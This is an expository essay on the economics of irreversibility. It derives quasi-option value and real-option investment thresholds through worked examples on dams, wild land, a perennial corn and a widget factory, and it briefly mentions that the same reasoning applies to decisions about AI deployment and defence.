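# Irreversibility, Quasi-Option Value and Precaution: The Economics and Its Use in AI Defence

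## Why a choice that cannot be undone needs a different rule

The economics of irreversibility is about decisions that cannot be undone and whose consequences people will understand better later. Its main result, called the irreversibility effect, is that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be less willing to take an irreversible step now. Economists have since worked out the conditions under which this result holds, and outside those conditions the effect can reverse.

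The usual example is a dam. A government can flood a valley for hydroelectric power this year, or leave it alone and decide again in ten years. Once the government floods the valley, it cannot get it back. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, points out that both the destruction of the valley's ecosystems and the spending on the dam are irreversible.

Economists studied a real case of this kind around 1970, when power companies wanted a licence to dam the Snake River in Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) compared the value of the electricity with the value of the undammed canyon, which analysts of water projects had mostly left out until then.

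### The standard rule

Governments and firms commonly judge a project by its expected net present value (NPV). The analyst estimates the benefits and costs in each future year, weights them by their probability, and discounts the later ones because money held today can earn interest. The expected NPV is the total of these benefits minus the total of these costs, and under the standard rule the project goes ahead if it is positive.

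This rule works when the choice is now or never. It can go wrong when the decision-maker can wait and will know more after waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and will make one widget a year for ever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected NPV of $300, and a firm that follows the rule builds.

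Suppose the firm waits a year instead. If the price rises, the factory is worth $1,650 and the firm builds it. If the price falls, the factory would be worth only $550, less than it costs, and the firm keeps its $800. This plan is worth $386 today, which is $86 more than building immediately, even though the firm gives up a year's sales.

The price forecast is the same in both calculations, but a firm that has already built must take whatever price comes, while a firm that has waited can choose not to build if the price is bad. An analyst who compares only building now with never building leaves out the best plan, which is to wait before deciding. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, trace this mistake to the habit in cost-benefit work of replacing uncertain quantities with their averages. Doing so leads to error when part of the decision could be put off until the uncertainty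 has gone.

The decision about the valley has the same structure. On today's best estimate, the electricity may be worth more than the canyon. Ten years of biological research might confirm that, or might show that the canyon is worth far more than anyone thought. A government that waits can use the findings to decide whether to build, but one that has already built is left with a reservoir whatever the research shows. If engineers could drain the reservoir and restore the valley cheaply, this advantage of waiting would largely disappear, because the government could build now and correct a mistake later.

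Waiting is not always right, and it has a cost because the valley produces no electricity in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, state that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. On their account, irreversibility reduces the benefits of the action, and the decision-maker then weighs the reduced benefits against the costs as usual. Sometimes waiting is impossible, as in Pindyck's examples of a patent or a mineral lease that is about to expire, and the standard rule then applies.

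### Degrees of irreversibility

Most losses can in principle be reversed, at some cost. In practice, a choice counts as irreversible if undoing it is impossible, or too costly, within the period that matters to the decision. A loss is recoverable if people can repair the damage in a limited time at a bearable cost.

Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, begin with the example of a manufacturer. If it produces too much one month, its stocks pile up and it can produce less the next, with little harm done. But if it builds too large a plant, it has to live with the mistake for years, because specialised machinery is hard to sell. Other spending is partly reversible. Pindyck notes that office equipment and cars have many possible buyers, but even new ones resell for well below their purchase price, so part of the outlay is a sunk cost, which the buyer cannot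 recover by reversing the decision.

An oversized plant matters a great deal to its owner but hardly at all to the wider economy. The loss of Yellowstone National Park's geysers would matter more widely. Fisher and Krutilla compare two uses for the geysers, as a natural spectacle and as a source of geothermal power. The United States has chosen to protect them, and Congress could reverse that decision at any time. Choosing power would have been irreversible, because drawing off the superheated water would eventually have lowered the underground pressure until the eruptions stopped, and no engineer could have restarted them.

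The distinction between reversible and irreversible actions depends partly on time and cost. Demolishing a dam does not restore the valley, because sediment has settled behind the wall and the waterlogged banks may have slid into the reservoir, and a different ecosystem will grow there. A clear-cut forest may return, but in many places only after centuries. Reiling and Anderson (1980) argue in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* that people treat an action as irreversible once the cost and time needed to reverse it pass some threshold, even if it is not strictly irreversible. They write that felling a redwood forest is different from destroying the last redwood seed, but that both are irreversible for practical purposes.

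The speed of repair has to be compared with how soon people would want it. Fisher and colleagues considered developed land that slowly reverts to the wild by itself. They doubted that this would give planners much more flexibility, since the land may revert much more slowly than changing demand would require.

Whether damage can be undone also depends on what people valued before it. A replanted hillside may suit campers but be worthless to someone who wants untouched wilderness. Fisher and Krutilla compare this with the art market, where suspicion of forgery alone can drastically reduce a painting's price, even if most museum visitors could not tell it from the original.

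Later theorists replaced the division into reversible and irreversible with a scale of flexibility. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) uses a version from the economists Jones and Ostroy, in which one position is more flexible than another if the same outlay lets a decision-maker move from it to a wider range of new positions. Complete irreversibility is the least flexible end of that scale.

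### Duration, lost choices and size

A permanent loss may deserve more weight than a temporary one for three reasons, which are easy to confuse. It lasts longer, it removes choices that later information would have made valuable, and it may be large enough for risk aversion or survival to matter. Only the second reason gives rise to quasi-option value.

Long-lasting losses don't require a new theory, since an analyst can add up the losses over all the years in which they occur. How much the later years add to the total depends on the discount rate. At 9 per cent, the central rate in the Hells Canyon study, the present value of a constant yearly loss that never ends is only about 8 per cent higher than that of the same loss over thirty years. At 2 per cent, it is more than twice as high.

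Duration mattered in Hells Canyon because the yearly loss would grow. Fisher and colleagues expected rising incomes and a larger population to increase demand for wilderness recreation, and better technology in other power stations to erode the dam's cost advantage. Given those trends, the canyon needed to provide only about $80,000 of benefits in the first year to match the dam over the whole period. Under their other assumptions, this figure ranged from about $40,000 to $147,000. They put the actual first-year benefit at about $900,000, counting only fishing and hunting. A conventional analyst would have compared $900,000 with the dam's $2.9 million a year and approved the dam.

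In this calculation, Fisher and colleagues treated the trends as known, so there was nothing to learn by waiting. Because the trends were unfavourable to the dam from the outset, they concluded that the companies should build at once or not at all, and permanence alone gave no reason to wait. They noted that a decision to leave the canyon alone could be revised later, for instance if energy costs stopped falling, but they did not estimate how much that advantage was worth.

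That advantage is quasi-option value, the gain from being able to use later information when the decision-maker has not taken the irreversible step. It exists only if useful information will actually arrive. A chapter in the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* states that if ignorance "cannot be resolved then there is nothing to be gained by delay". The loss does not have to be a disaster, as Pindyck's $800 factory shows. Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as the correction an analysis needs if the analyst has ignored the prospect of learning. It is not a separate benefit of the valley, like fishing or scenery, and an analyst who has already allowed for learning would count it twice by adding it.

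The size of a loss matters separately from whether it can be undone, and a large temporary loss can raise the same problem as a permanent one. Zeckhauser (1969), in *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences*, imagines a community of a hundred households, each with a house worth $10,000 and another $10,000 in other wealth. One house burns down every year. The average loss is $100 per household, but under his assumptions a household that dislikes risk would pay about $138 to avoid it. If the households insure one another, each can remove its risk for $100.

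Now suppose that fires always spread, so that each year there is one chance in a hundred that every house burns. The average loss is still $100 per household, or $10,000 for the whole community. Mutual insurance is now useless, because everyone would claim at once. The households would do better to rent a fire engine that stops all fires, even at $12,000 a year. They would be right to pay more than the average loss even if they had nothing left to learn about fires.

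It helps to distinguish how long a loss lasts, which choices it removes and how large it is, because each calls for different evidence. A dispute about duration depends on discount rates and forecasts of how the loss will grow. A dispute about lost choices depends on what people will learn and whether they will learn it in time to act. A dispute about size depends on whether the losses would fall on a few people whom others can compensate or on everyone together.

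### Where the idea came from

The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced the word "option" to this literature in 1964. He imagined a private owner of a park like Sequoia National Park who charges each visitor the most they will pay, and who closes the park if the revenue does not cover the costs. Weisbrod objected that people who might visit one day would pay something to keep that possibility, but the owner cannot charge them, so closing the park could be a mistake for society. He called this willingness to pay "option demand" and thought it significant where people buy something rarely and unpredictably, and where restarting supply is very expensive.

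Economists argued for more than a decade over whether option value was an additional value. Zeckhauser objected that if the owner will charge future visitors all that a visit is worth to them, they gain nothing by coming and so would pay nothing now for the right to come. Others held that option value was a new name for consumer's surplus, the difference between what buyers would pay and what they do pay. Charles Cicchetti and A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1971 that it was a separate and positive amount for people who dislike risk. Richard Schmalensee replied a year later that even for them it could be positive or negative.

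Weisbrod's option value survived only as a kind of risk premium, which is zero for people who are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. This was a problem for anyone who wanted to use it in public decisions, because Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind had argued in 1970 that a government can spread the risk of a project over so many taxpayers that the cost of bearing it almost vanishes. Schmalensee answered that the benefits of public projects often go to a small part of the population, in which case spreading the risk does little to reduce that cost. Reiling and Anderson reviewed the exchange and were inclined to think that adjusting cost-benefit studies for option value was either impossible or unwarranted.

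In 1974 Arrow and Fisher gave the argument a different foundation by showing that the prospect of learning adds value to preserving a wilderness even when the decision-maker is risk-neutral. The same year Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often, even if they are risk-neutral. Spreading the risk over more taxpayers does not remove this effect, because it comes from losing the ability to respond to new information.

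Arrow and Fisher named the extra value "quasi-option value", and Henry wrote of the "irreversibility effect". The term "option value" on its own is best avoided because it has two meanings. According to the OECD chapter, environmental economists use it for the risk premium that grew out of Weisbrod's work, while in finance it means the value of being able to delay an investment.

Economists have since applied the reasoning beyond wilderness, to greenhouse gas emissions and the introduction of genetically modified crops. It now applies to artificial intelligence, because developers and governments are deciding how fast to deploy systems whose harms researchers are still discovering, and some of those harms may be irreversible. It also applies to defence against AI-enabled attacks, where a limited budget has to cover both repairable damage, such as lost files that a backup can restore, and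 permanent damage, such as deaths from an engineered disease.

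## How quasi-option value is derived

Quasi-option value (QOV) has an exact definition in a two-period model. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) presents a version of the model that combines the 1974 work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry with Hanemann's notation. The model uses little more than averages and choosing the larger of two numbers.

### The model

A government owns a tract of wild land and decides how much of it to develop in each of two periods, the present and the future. The share developed now, d₁, lies between 0 and 1. In the second period, the government can develop a further share, d₂, which brings the total to d₁ + d₂. Development is irreversible, so d₂ cannot be negative.

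The first-period benefits, B₁(d₁), come from both the developed land and the remaining wild land, and the government knows them. The second-period benefits are B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), where θ (theta) stands for whatever the government does not yet know, such as whether a plant on the land has a medical use. B₂ is already a present value, so no discount rate appears in the formulas. The government wants the highest expected total benefit over the two periods, and the derivation does not assume that it dislikes risk.

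Two assumptions keep the result simple. One is that benefits are linear in the amount of development. Each hectare developed then changes the total by the same amount, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing, and the government only has to compare d₁ = 0 with d₁ = 1. Fisher and Krutilla extend this to a large and varied area by dividing it into plots, each with its own linear benefits. If the value of one plot does not depend on what happens to the others, a government that expects to learn will develop no more plots now than one that does not, and perhaps fewer.

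The other assumption is that the government learns the same amount whether or not it develops. Fisher and Krutilla think this is reasonable for wild land, because knowledge about a species comes from research that needs its habitat intact. The result can fail if the government can choose any level of development between none and full, or if it can learn only by developing.

The value of each first-period choice can now be written down, with V∗ for a government that will learn nothing before the second period and V̂ for one that will learn θ. E means the probability-weighted average. If the government develops now, it has no decision left to make, and the value is the same in both cases:

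V∗(1) = V̂(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

If it preserves the land now and learns nothing, it has to pick the later use on today's averages:

V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

If it preserves the land now and then learns θ, it can pick whichever use has turned out better:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The last two lines contain the same benefits and probabilities and differ only in the order of two steps. Without learning, the government averages the benefits across the possible cases and then chooses, whereas with learning it chooses in each case and the results are averaged afterwards.

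### Why learning favours preserving

A result in mathematics called Jensen's inequality covers this difference. It applies to convex functions, which are those whose graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. For any convex function, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. The maximum of two numbers is a convex function of those numbers, and so:

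E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] ≥ max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

For a maximum, the inequality also has a short proof of its own:

1. Whatever θ turns out to be, the better of the two uses is worth at least as much as preserved land. This holds in every case, so it also holds on average, and the left-hand side is at least E[B₂(0, θ)].
2. By the same reasoning, the better use is always worth at least as much as developed land, and the left-hand side is at least E[B₂(1, θ)].
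3. The left-hand side is therefore at least as large as the larger of the two averages, which is the right-hand side.

Adding B₁(0) to both sides gives V̂(0) ≥ V∗(0). Learning raises the value of preserving, or at worst leaves it alone. It does nothing for the value of developing, because a government that has already developed the land receives B₂(1, θ) whatever it discovers. QOV is the rise in the value of preserving:

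QOV = V̂(0) − V∗(0)

QOV is zero if one use is at least as good as the other in every case the government thinks possible, since no discovery could then change its choice. It is positive if each use is strictly better in some possible case.

The prospect of learning therefore leads some governments to preserve land they would otherwise have developed, but never the reverse. This is the irreversibility effect for an all-or-nothing choice.

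People in a laboratory seem to choose roughly this way. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) studied how the prospect of more information affected subjects who made a portfolio choice and then an investment choice, and report strong support for Henry's version of the effect.

### The valley in numbers

Suppose developing the valley yields 2 now and preserving it yields nothing. In the second period, developed land will certainly yield 5. Preserved land will be worth 20 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, so its average value is 4.

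Without learning, developing now is better than preserving. Developing now is worth 2 + 5 = 7. Preserving now is worth only 5, because in the second period the government would compare the averages, 5 for developing and 4 for preserving, and develop then.

With learning, a government that has preserved the valley will keep it if it proves to be worth 20 and develop it otherwise. Preserving is then worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 on average. Developing now is still worth 7, so preserving is better. Learning raises the value of preserving from 5 to 8, and QOV is this increase of 3.

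A quicker calculation gives the same figure. Learning changes the government's later choice only if the valley proves to be worth 20. That happens with probability 0.2, and the government then gains 20 − 5 = 15 by not having developed, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 15 = 3. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) similarly describes the quantity as the expected loss in cases where the decision-maker would reverse the development if that were possible.

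Now suppose that developing yields 4 immediately instead of 2. Developing is then worth 9 and preserving with learning is still worth 8, so the government should develop at once. QOV is still 3, because nothing about the second period has changed. A positive QOV therefore justifies waiting only if it outweighs what the government gives up by waiting.

When developed land has the higher average value, as it does here, the government should develop now only if the immediate gain, B₁(1) − B₁(0), is greater than QOV. In the valley QOV is 3, so a gain of 2 is too small and a gain of 4 is enough.

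A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that QOV could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused QOV with the net benefit of preserving, which is V̂(0) − V̂(1). In the second version of the valley, this net benefit is 8 − 9 = −1, while QOV is 3. Both sides agreed that an analyst gets QOV from a full decision analysis and cannot estimate it separately beforehand.

Fisher and Hanemann also describe QOV as a shadow tax, meaning a charge that exists only in the calculation. An official who ignores learning compares 7 for developing with 5 for preserving. Subtracting 3 from the value of developing makes the comparison 4 against 5, so the official preserves the valley. With the larger immediate gain, the comparison becomes 6 against 5, and the official correctly approves the project. Adding a subsidy of 3 to the value of preserving has the same effect.

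### Comparing QOV with an ordinary NPV

An analyst who compares QOV with an expected NPV they have already calculated can reach the wrong conclusion, because the NPV usually compares developing now with never developing. In the valley, never developing is worth 4 and developing now is worth 7, so the NPV is 3. QOV is also 3, which suggests that developing now and preserving are equally good, but preserving is better by 1.

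The missing amount is the simple option value (SOV), the gain from being able to act later instead of never, with no new information. A government that waits and learns nothing can still develop in the second period and receive 5 instead of 4, so SOV is 1. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) proves the general rule that developing now is strictly better only if the NPV exceeds the sum of QOV and SOV. In the valley example that sum is 4, which is more than the NPV of 3 in the first version and less than the NPV of 5 in the second.

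Traeger also works through a case in which delay reduces a project's value. The project costs 1 and will pay either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so its NPV is 1. The decision-maker can instead wait one period, learn which payoff is coming, and invest only if it is 4, but the cost and payoff are then multiplied by a discount factor β. SOV is β and QOV is half of β, so waiting is better only if their sum, 1.5β, exceeds the NPV of 1, which requires β above two-thirds. If the wait lasts ten years, that corresponds to a discount rate below about 4.1 per cent a year. At a higher rate the decision-maker should invest immediately, even though half of such projects pay nothing and waiting would reveal which.

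Traeger describes QOV as the value of learning given that the project has been postponed. The Dixit–Pindyck option value, from the finance literature, is the net value of being able to postpone.

### What makes QOV larger or smaller

QOV measures how much learning would help, not how much the valley is worth. Suppose the chance that the preserved valley is worth 20 rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Its average value rises from 4 to 10, which makes the case for preserving it much stronger, but QOV falls from 3 to 2.5. The government would now preserve the valley even without learning more, so learning helps only if it shows that the valley should be developed.

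A wider spread of possible values has the opposite effect. If the valley may be worth 40 with probability 0.1, its average is still 4, but QOV rises to 3.5. The government can avoid the bad outcomes by developing later, and it keeps the benefit of the good one. Jensen's inequality also implies that, as long as the value of developed land is certain, spreading out the possible values of preserved land without changing their average never lowers QOV.

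The model also assumes that the government learns θ exactly, but real research can be wrong. Graham-Tomasi treats perfect information as a special case of better information. Suppose a biological survey of the original valley is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the valley is valuable. It will report a valuable valley with probability 0.26, and that report will be correct about 69 per cent of the time. The valley would then be worth 13.8 on average, so the government would keep it. After the opposite report, the government would develop it. Preserving now is therefore worth 7.3, which is still more than 7, and QOV is 2.3.

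If the survey is right only 80 per cent of the time, preserving is worth 6.6 and the government should develop now. Preserving becomes the better choice when the survey's accuracy is above about 86 per cent. A survey that is right 55 per cent of the time has no value in this decision, because even after a favourable report the valley's average value would be below 5 and the government would develop anyway.

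QOV also depends on when the information arrives. Suppose the research is perfect but has only a 60 per cent chance of finishing before the government must decide again. QOV is then 60 per cent of 3, or 1.8. That makes preserving worth 6.8, which is less than developing now. Anyone arguing for waiting therefore has to estimate how good the information will be and when it will arrive.

### A value of information, on one condition

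The expected value of perfect information, a measure decision theorists already had, looks much like QOV. It is the difference between the best a decision-maker can expect with the information and the best without it. Jon Conrad argued in 1980 that the two were the same.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that QOV differs from the unconditional value of information. QOV is the value of information if the government preserves the land in the first period, so it compares V̂(0) with V∗(0), which both assume that the land is still wild. The unconditional value assumes that the government makes its best first-period choice in each case, so it compares the larger of V̂(0) and V̂(1) with the larger of V∗(0) and V∗(1).

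The valley example shows how much the two can differ. The table gives three values for the immediate gain from developing, one of which is a loss of 1.

| Immediate gain from developing | Value of developing now | Value of preserving, without learning | Value of preserving, with learning | QOV | Unconditional value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
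| 4 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

In the top row, the government preserves the valley with or without learning, so the condition makes no difference and the two values are equal. In the middle row, learning changes the decision. Without it, the government would have developed and received 7, so the information raises its payoff only from 7 to 8. In the bottom row, the government develops either way and never uses the information, so the information is worth nothing to it.

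QOV is never smaller than the unconditional value. QOV is what the government could achieve with information minus what it would get by preserving without information. The unconditional value starts from the same amount but subtracts what the government would get from its best choice without information, which is at least as much. If the government would develop even with information, the unconditional value is zero and QOV is at least zero.

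Graham-Tomasi uses this to explain Conrad's result. Conrad gave a numerical example in which the two measures matched, but he implicitly assumed that preserving was the best first choice both with and without learning, as in the top row of the table.

The difference matters when a government decides how much to spend on research, because QOV can be much larger than the right research budget, even though it is the right correction for the development decision. With an immediate gain of 2, the government should pay at most 1 for a perfect study of the valley, although QOV is 3. If it paid 3, it would end up with 5, when it could have had 7 by developing without a study. With an immediate gain of 4, it should pay nothing for the study.

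Some economists define QOV as a change in expected benefits, and others as the shadow tax that would correct a decision made without regard to learning. The two are equal in the all-or-nothing model. They differ when a government can develop part of the land and each further hectare adds less benefit than the one before. The tax then applies to each unit of development and depends on the loss from the last unit, while the change in benefits is a total. Graham-Tomasi suggested calling the tax the "quasi-option tax" and keeping QOV for the total.

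Fisher and Hanemann propose measuring QOV by asking how much the planner would pay for information about future benefits, available before the later decision, assuming that the planner does not develop now. That assumption is Hanemann's condition, and without it the planner would be valuing something other than QOV. The answer might still depend on whether the interviewer asks what the planner would pay to get the information or what the planner would accept to go without it. These amounts can differ unless the planner regards income as a perfect substitute for information.

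This proposal is hard to reconcile with their earlier agreement with Freeman that QOV is a result of a full analysis. A planner would already need a good idea of the probabilities and benefits to answer reliably, and could use those to make the decision.

### A perennial corn

Fisher and Hanemann also calculated QOV from a mixture of real and invented figures. Their example is a wild relative of corn that botanists found in the 1970s in the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. It grows back every year, while farmers have to replant ordinary corn each season. It is also immune to several major corn viruses, but the calculation covers only the possible benefit of perennial growth.

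That benefit could be large. Fisher and Krutilla put the cost of seed and of preparing the ground at about $150 per hectare in the United States, where farmers planted about 28 million hectares of corn. Avoiding that cost would save around $4 billion a year. They called the figure highly conjectural because a perennial crop might yield less and need more herbicide. On the other hand, less ploughing would probably reduce soil erosion.

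In Fisher and Hanemann's version, if the land stays wild, breeders may produce a perennial corn that is cheaper to grow. This would lower the supply curve for corn, and the benefit is the combined gain to buyers and growers. If someone develops the land, the wild plant is lost and the development earns an uncertain return. The table separates what Fisher and Hanemann took from data, what they assumed and what they calculated. The dollar amounts are annual and undiscounted.

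| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US demand and supply for corn | Two straight-line equations | Simplified from estimates published in 1981 |
| Price at which the current supply curve begins | $1.97 a bushel | Calculation from the supply equation |
| The same price with the best possible new corn | $1.25 a bushel | Assumption |
| Largest possible benefit from preserving | $6.82 billion | Calculation |
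| Chance of any benefit from preserving | 25 per cent | Assumption |
| Largest possible benefit from developing | $7 billion | Assumption, chosen to be of similar size |
| Chance of a positive benefit from developing | 90 per cent | Assumption |
| Expected future benefit from preserving | $0.763 billion | Calculation |
| Expected future benefit from developing | $3.111 billion | Calculation |
| QOV | $0.328 billion | Calculation |

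These results depend on some further assumptions. The new supply curve is equally likely to take any position within its range, and the return from development is equally likely to take any value within its own range. The new corn changes where the supply curve begins but not its slope. By the second period, the decision-maker knows exactly what each use is worth.

On average, future development is worth about four times as much as future preservation. A decision-maker who ignored learning would develop the land if the immediate benefits of development were even slightly greater than those of preservation, but one who took learning into account would require a margin of at least $0.328 billion.

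The size of QOV depends on the chance that the averages will prove misleading. Under these assumptions, preserving the land has about a one-in-five chance of turning out to be the better use. Roughly $0.30 billion of the QOV comes from cases in which the new corn succeeds and is worth more than development. The other $0.03 billion or so comes from cases in which the corn fails but development would have lost money, so waiting avoids a bad investment.

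We can't tell from this what the Mexican land was really worth. Fisher and Hanemann admit that they were "cheating", because they wrote after botanists had found the plant. They suggest reading the result as the QOV in about 1976, before the discovery. Their calculation also merges uncertainty about whether anyone will find a useful plant with uncertainty about whether breeders can turn it into a cheaper crop.

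The least realistic input is probably the return from development. An average of $3.1 billion a year is a lot for a remote mountainside, and they chose the range to match the possible benefits of the corn, not from any study of the land. If development could earn at most a few million dollars, preservation would have a much higher average return. QOV would then also be at most a few million dollars, because learning could only add the chance to develop after all. The high QOV in the example therefore depends on development having returns comparable to those of preservation.

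Fisher and Hanemann say that a real decision would require researchers to study the area, inventory its plants and animals, and estimate the chance that any of them would eventually produce something valuable.

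## Real options and the threshold for acting now

Economists developed the idea of quasi-option value by studying decisions about wild land. Those who study business investment approached the same problem through the pricing of financial options. They use the term "real option" for the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Their work gives a threshold for how far a project's value must exceed its cost before a decision-maker should invest rather than wait.

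### An investment as a call option

A call option on a share gives its holder the right to buy the share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. If the share rises above that price, the holder can buy it and make a profit. If it doesn't, the holder does nothing and loses only what the option cost. Pindyck points out that a firm is in the same position when it can delay an investment, with the sunk cost as the exercise price and the completed project as the share. Firms hold such options because they own patents or land, or because they have skills and a reputation that others lack.

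A firm that invests gives up the option to invest later, and the value of that option is part of the cost of investing. In Pindyck's example, a widget factory costs $800 to build and would be worth $1,100 today, but the opportunity to build it is worth $386 to a firm that can wait a year. The full cost of building now is therefore $1,186, more than the factory's $1,100 value. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the sales lost by waiting a year would outweigh the chance to avoid a bad investment.

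The firm could protect itself against a fall in price by selling widgets in advance at a fixed price, but this would not change the decision. The hedge removes the risk but leaves the NPV of building now at $300, and waiting is still worth $386. As with quasi-option value (QOV), the result does not depend on a dislike of risk.

### The threshold

The widget firm learns everything it needs after one year, but in many investments news keeps arriving. For such cases, McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived a formula for the margin by which benefits must exceed costs before investing is worthwhile. One of their examples is a canal that a government might build through Everglades National Park. Building would damage the park's ecology irreparably, while a decision to wait can be changed at any time, so the government should build only if the benefits exceed the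 costs by that margin.

In their model, P is the present value of a project's benefits if the decision-maker invests today, and I is the sunk cost. The decision-maker knows P today but cannot be sure how it will change. Over a short time dt, it changes by

dP = αP dt + σP dz

Here α (alpha) is the expected growth rate of P, and the volatility, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of P's yearly percentage changes. The term dz is a random movement with an average of zero and a variance of dt. This process is geometric Brownian motion. The right to invest never expires.

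The solution also depends on the risk-free interest rate, r, and the payout rate, δ (delta). The payout rate is the yearly benefit that the decision-maker misses by not having the completed project, as a share of the project's value. It corresponds to the dividend on a share, which goes to the shareholder but not to someone who holds only an option to buy the share. The payout rate equals the total return that investors require from the project minus α.

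Suppose the decision-maker plans to invest when P first reaches some trigger value C. A dollar received at that moment is worth (P/C)^β today, where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

The exponent β (beta) shows how quickly a dollar loses value as the trigger moves further away. It is greater than 1 whenever δ is positive. The whole plan is worth the net payoff at the trigger multiplied by the value of a dollar received then:

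(C − I) × (P/C)^β

A higher trigger gives a larger payoff, but the payoff comes later and may never come. Raising C by 1 per cent lowers the value of each dollar by about β per cent and raises the net payoff by about C/(C − I) per cent. At the best trigger these two effects cancel, so C/(C − I) = β. Rearranging this gives the rule that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made well known in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*:

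Invest when P ≥ [β/(β − 1)] × I

With an interest rate of 4 per cent, a payout rate of 4 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, σ² is 0.04 and r − δ is zero. β is then ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, and the threshold is β/(β − 1) = 2 times the sunk cost.

Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $150 million today, so its NPV is $50 million. If the firm waits until the project is worth $200 million, it will gain $100 million net. Each dollar of that gain is worth (150/200)² today, or about 56 cents, so waiting is worth $56 million, which is more than the $50 million from investing now. If investors are risk-neutral, these rates imply no expected growth in P, and there is a one-in-four chance that the project never reaches $200 million and the firm never invests.

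The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), reports that for reasonable parameter values a firm should wait until benefits are twice the investment cost. The following calculations from the formula show that the factor of two is not a general rule.

| Interest rate, r | Payout rate, δ | Volatility, σ | β | Threshold, as a multiple of the sunk cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
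| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 |
| 4% | 2% | 20% | 1.41 | 3.41 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.39 |
| 8% | 4% | 20% | 1.56 | 2.78 |
| 8% | 8% | 20% | 2.56 | 1.64 |

Higher volatility raises the threshold, but it also makes the option more valuable. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict.

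In the canal example, the cost I includes the lost recreation as well as construction, and the value of that recreation may also change. McDonald and Siegel show that the rule then applies to the ratio of benefits to costs, and that the threshold depends on the volatility of this ratio. If benefits and costs tend to rise and fall together, the ratio varies less and the threshold is lower.

The formula is also harder to apply to public projects, because it was developed for markets in which investors can trade an asset whose price moves with the project's value. Those prices determine the right discount rate, but no such asset exists for a canal through a wetland. An analyst can still solve the problem by choosing a discount rate, but Pindyck notes that no theory identifies the correct one without restrictive assumptions about preferences. The threshold for a public project therefore depends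 partly on a discount rate that the analyst has to choose and defend.

### What makes waiting costly

If waiting cost nothing, nobody in this model would ever invest, however large the NPV. The payout rate eventually makes investing worthwhile. In Pindyck's example of an apartment building, someone who holds only an option to buy may gain from a rise in the price but receives no rent. The higher the rent relative to the price, the more each year of waiting costs, and the lower the threshold for investing. When the payout rate is extremely high, the choice is in effect now or never, and the ordinary NPV rule applies again.

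The effect of interest rates on the threshold depends on what is held fixed. Pindyck holds the payout rate fixed. Doubling the interest rate from 4 to 8 per cent then raises the threshold from 2 to 2.78, because a higher rate lowers the present value of a sunk cost paid later but does not change the project's value. McDonald and Siegel instead hold the project's expected growth fixed, so the payout rate must also rise from 4 to 8 per cent, and the threshold falls to 1.64. A claim that higher interest rates favour waiting or acting therefore needs to state whether the payout rate or expected growth is held fixed.

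The risk that an opportunity will disappear is another reason not to wait. McDonald and Siegel consider an innovator whose product could suddenly become worthless because someone else introduces a better one. They show that raising the hazard, which is the chance per year of this happening given that it has not happened yet, has the same effect on the threshold as raising the interest rate by the same amount with growth held fixed. With a 4 per cent interest rate, no expected growth and 20 per cent volatility, a hazard of 4 per cent a year lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.64. A project with this risk has to pay out more each year to be worth the same amount today, so the innovator loses more by waiting.

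### The bad news principle

Volatility includes good surprises as well as bad ones, but only the bad ones are a reason to wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) shows that an investor should invest now only if the cost of waiting one more period is greater than the expected mistake. The expected mistake is the probability that the next period's information will make the investor regret having invested, multiplied by the average size of the mistake in those cases.

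To apply the rule to Pindyck's factory, start with the cost of waiting. Waiting a year loses $100 of sales but delays spending $800, which saves about $73, so the net cost is about $27. If the price falls, a firm that has already built will have paid $800 for a factory worth $550, a mistake of $250. There is a one-half chance of this happening in a year, so the expected cost of the mistake is about $114 in today's money. This exceeds the cost of waiting by about $86, the same as the difference between the two plans found earlier.

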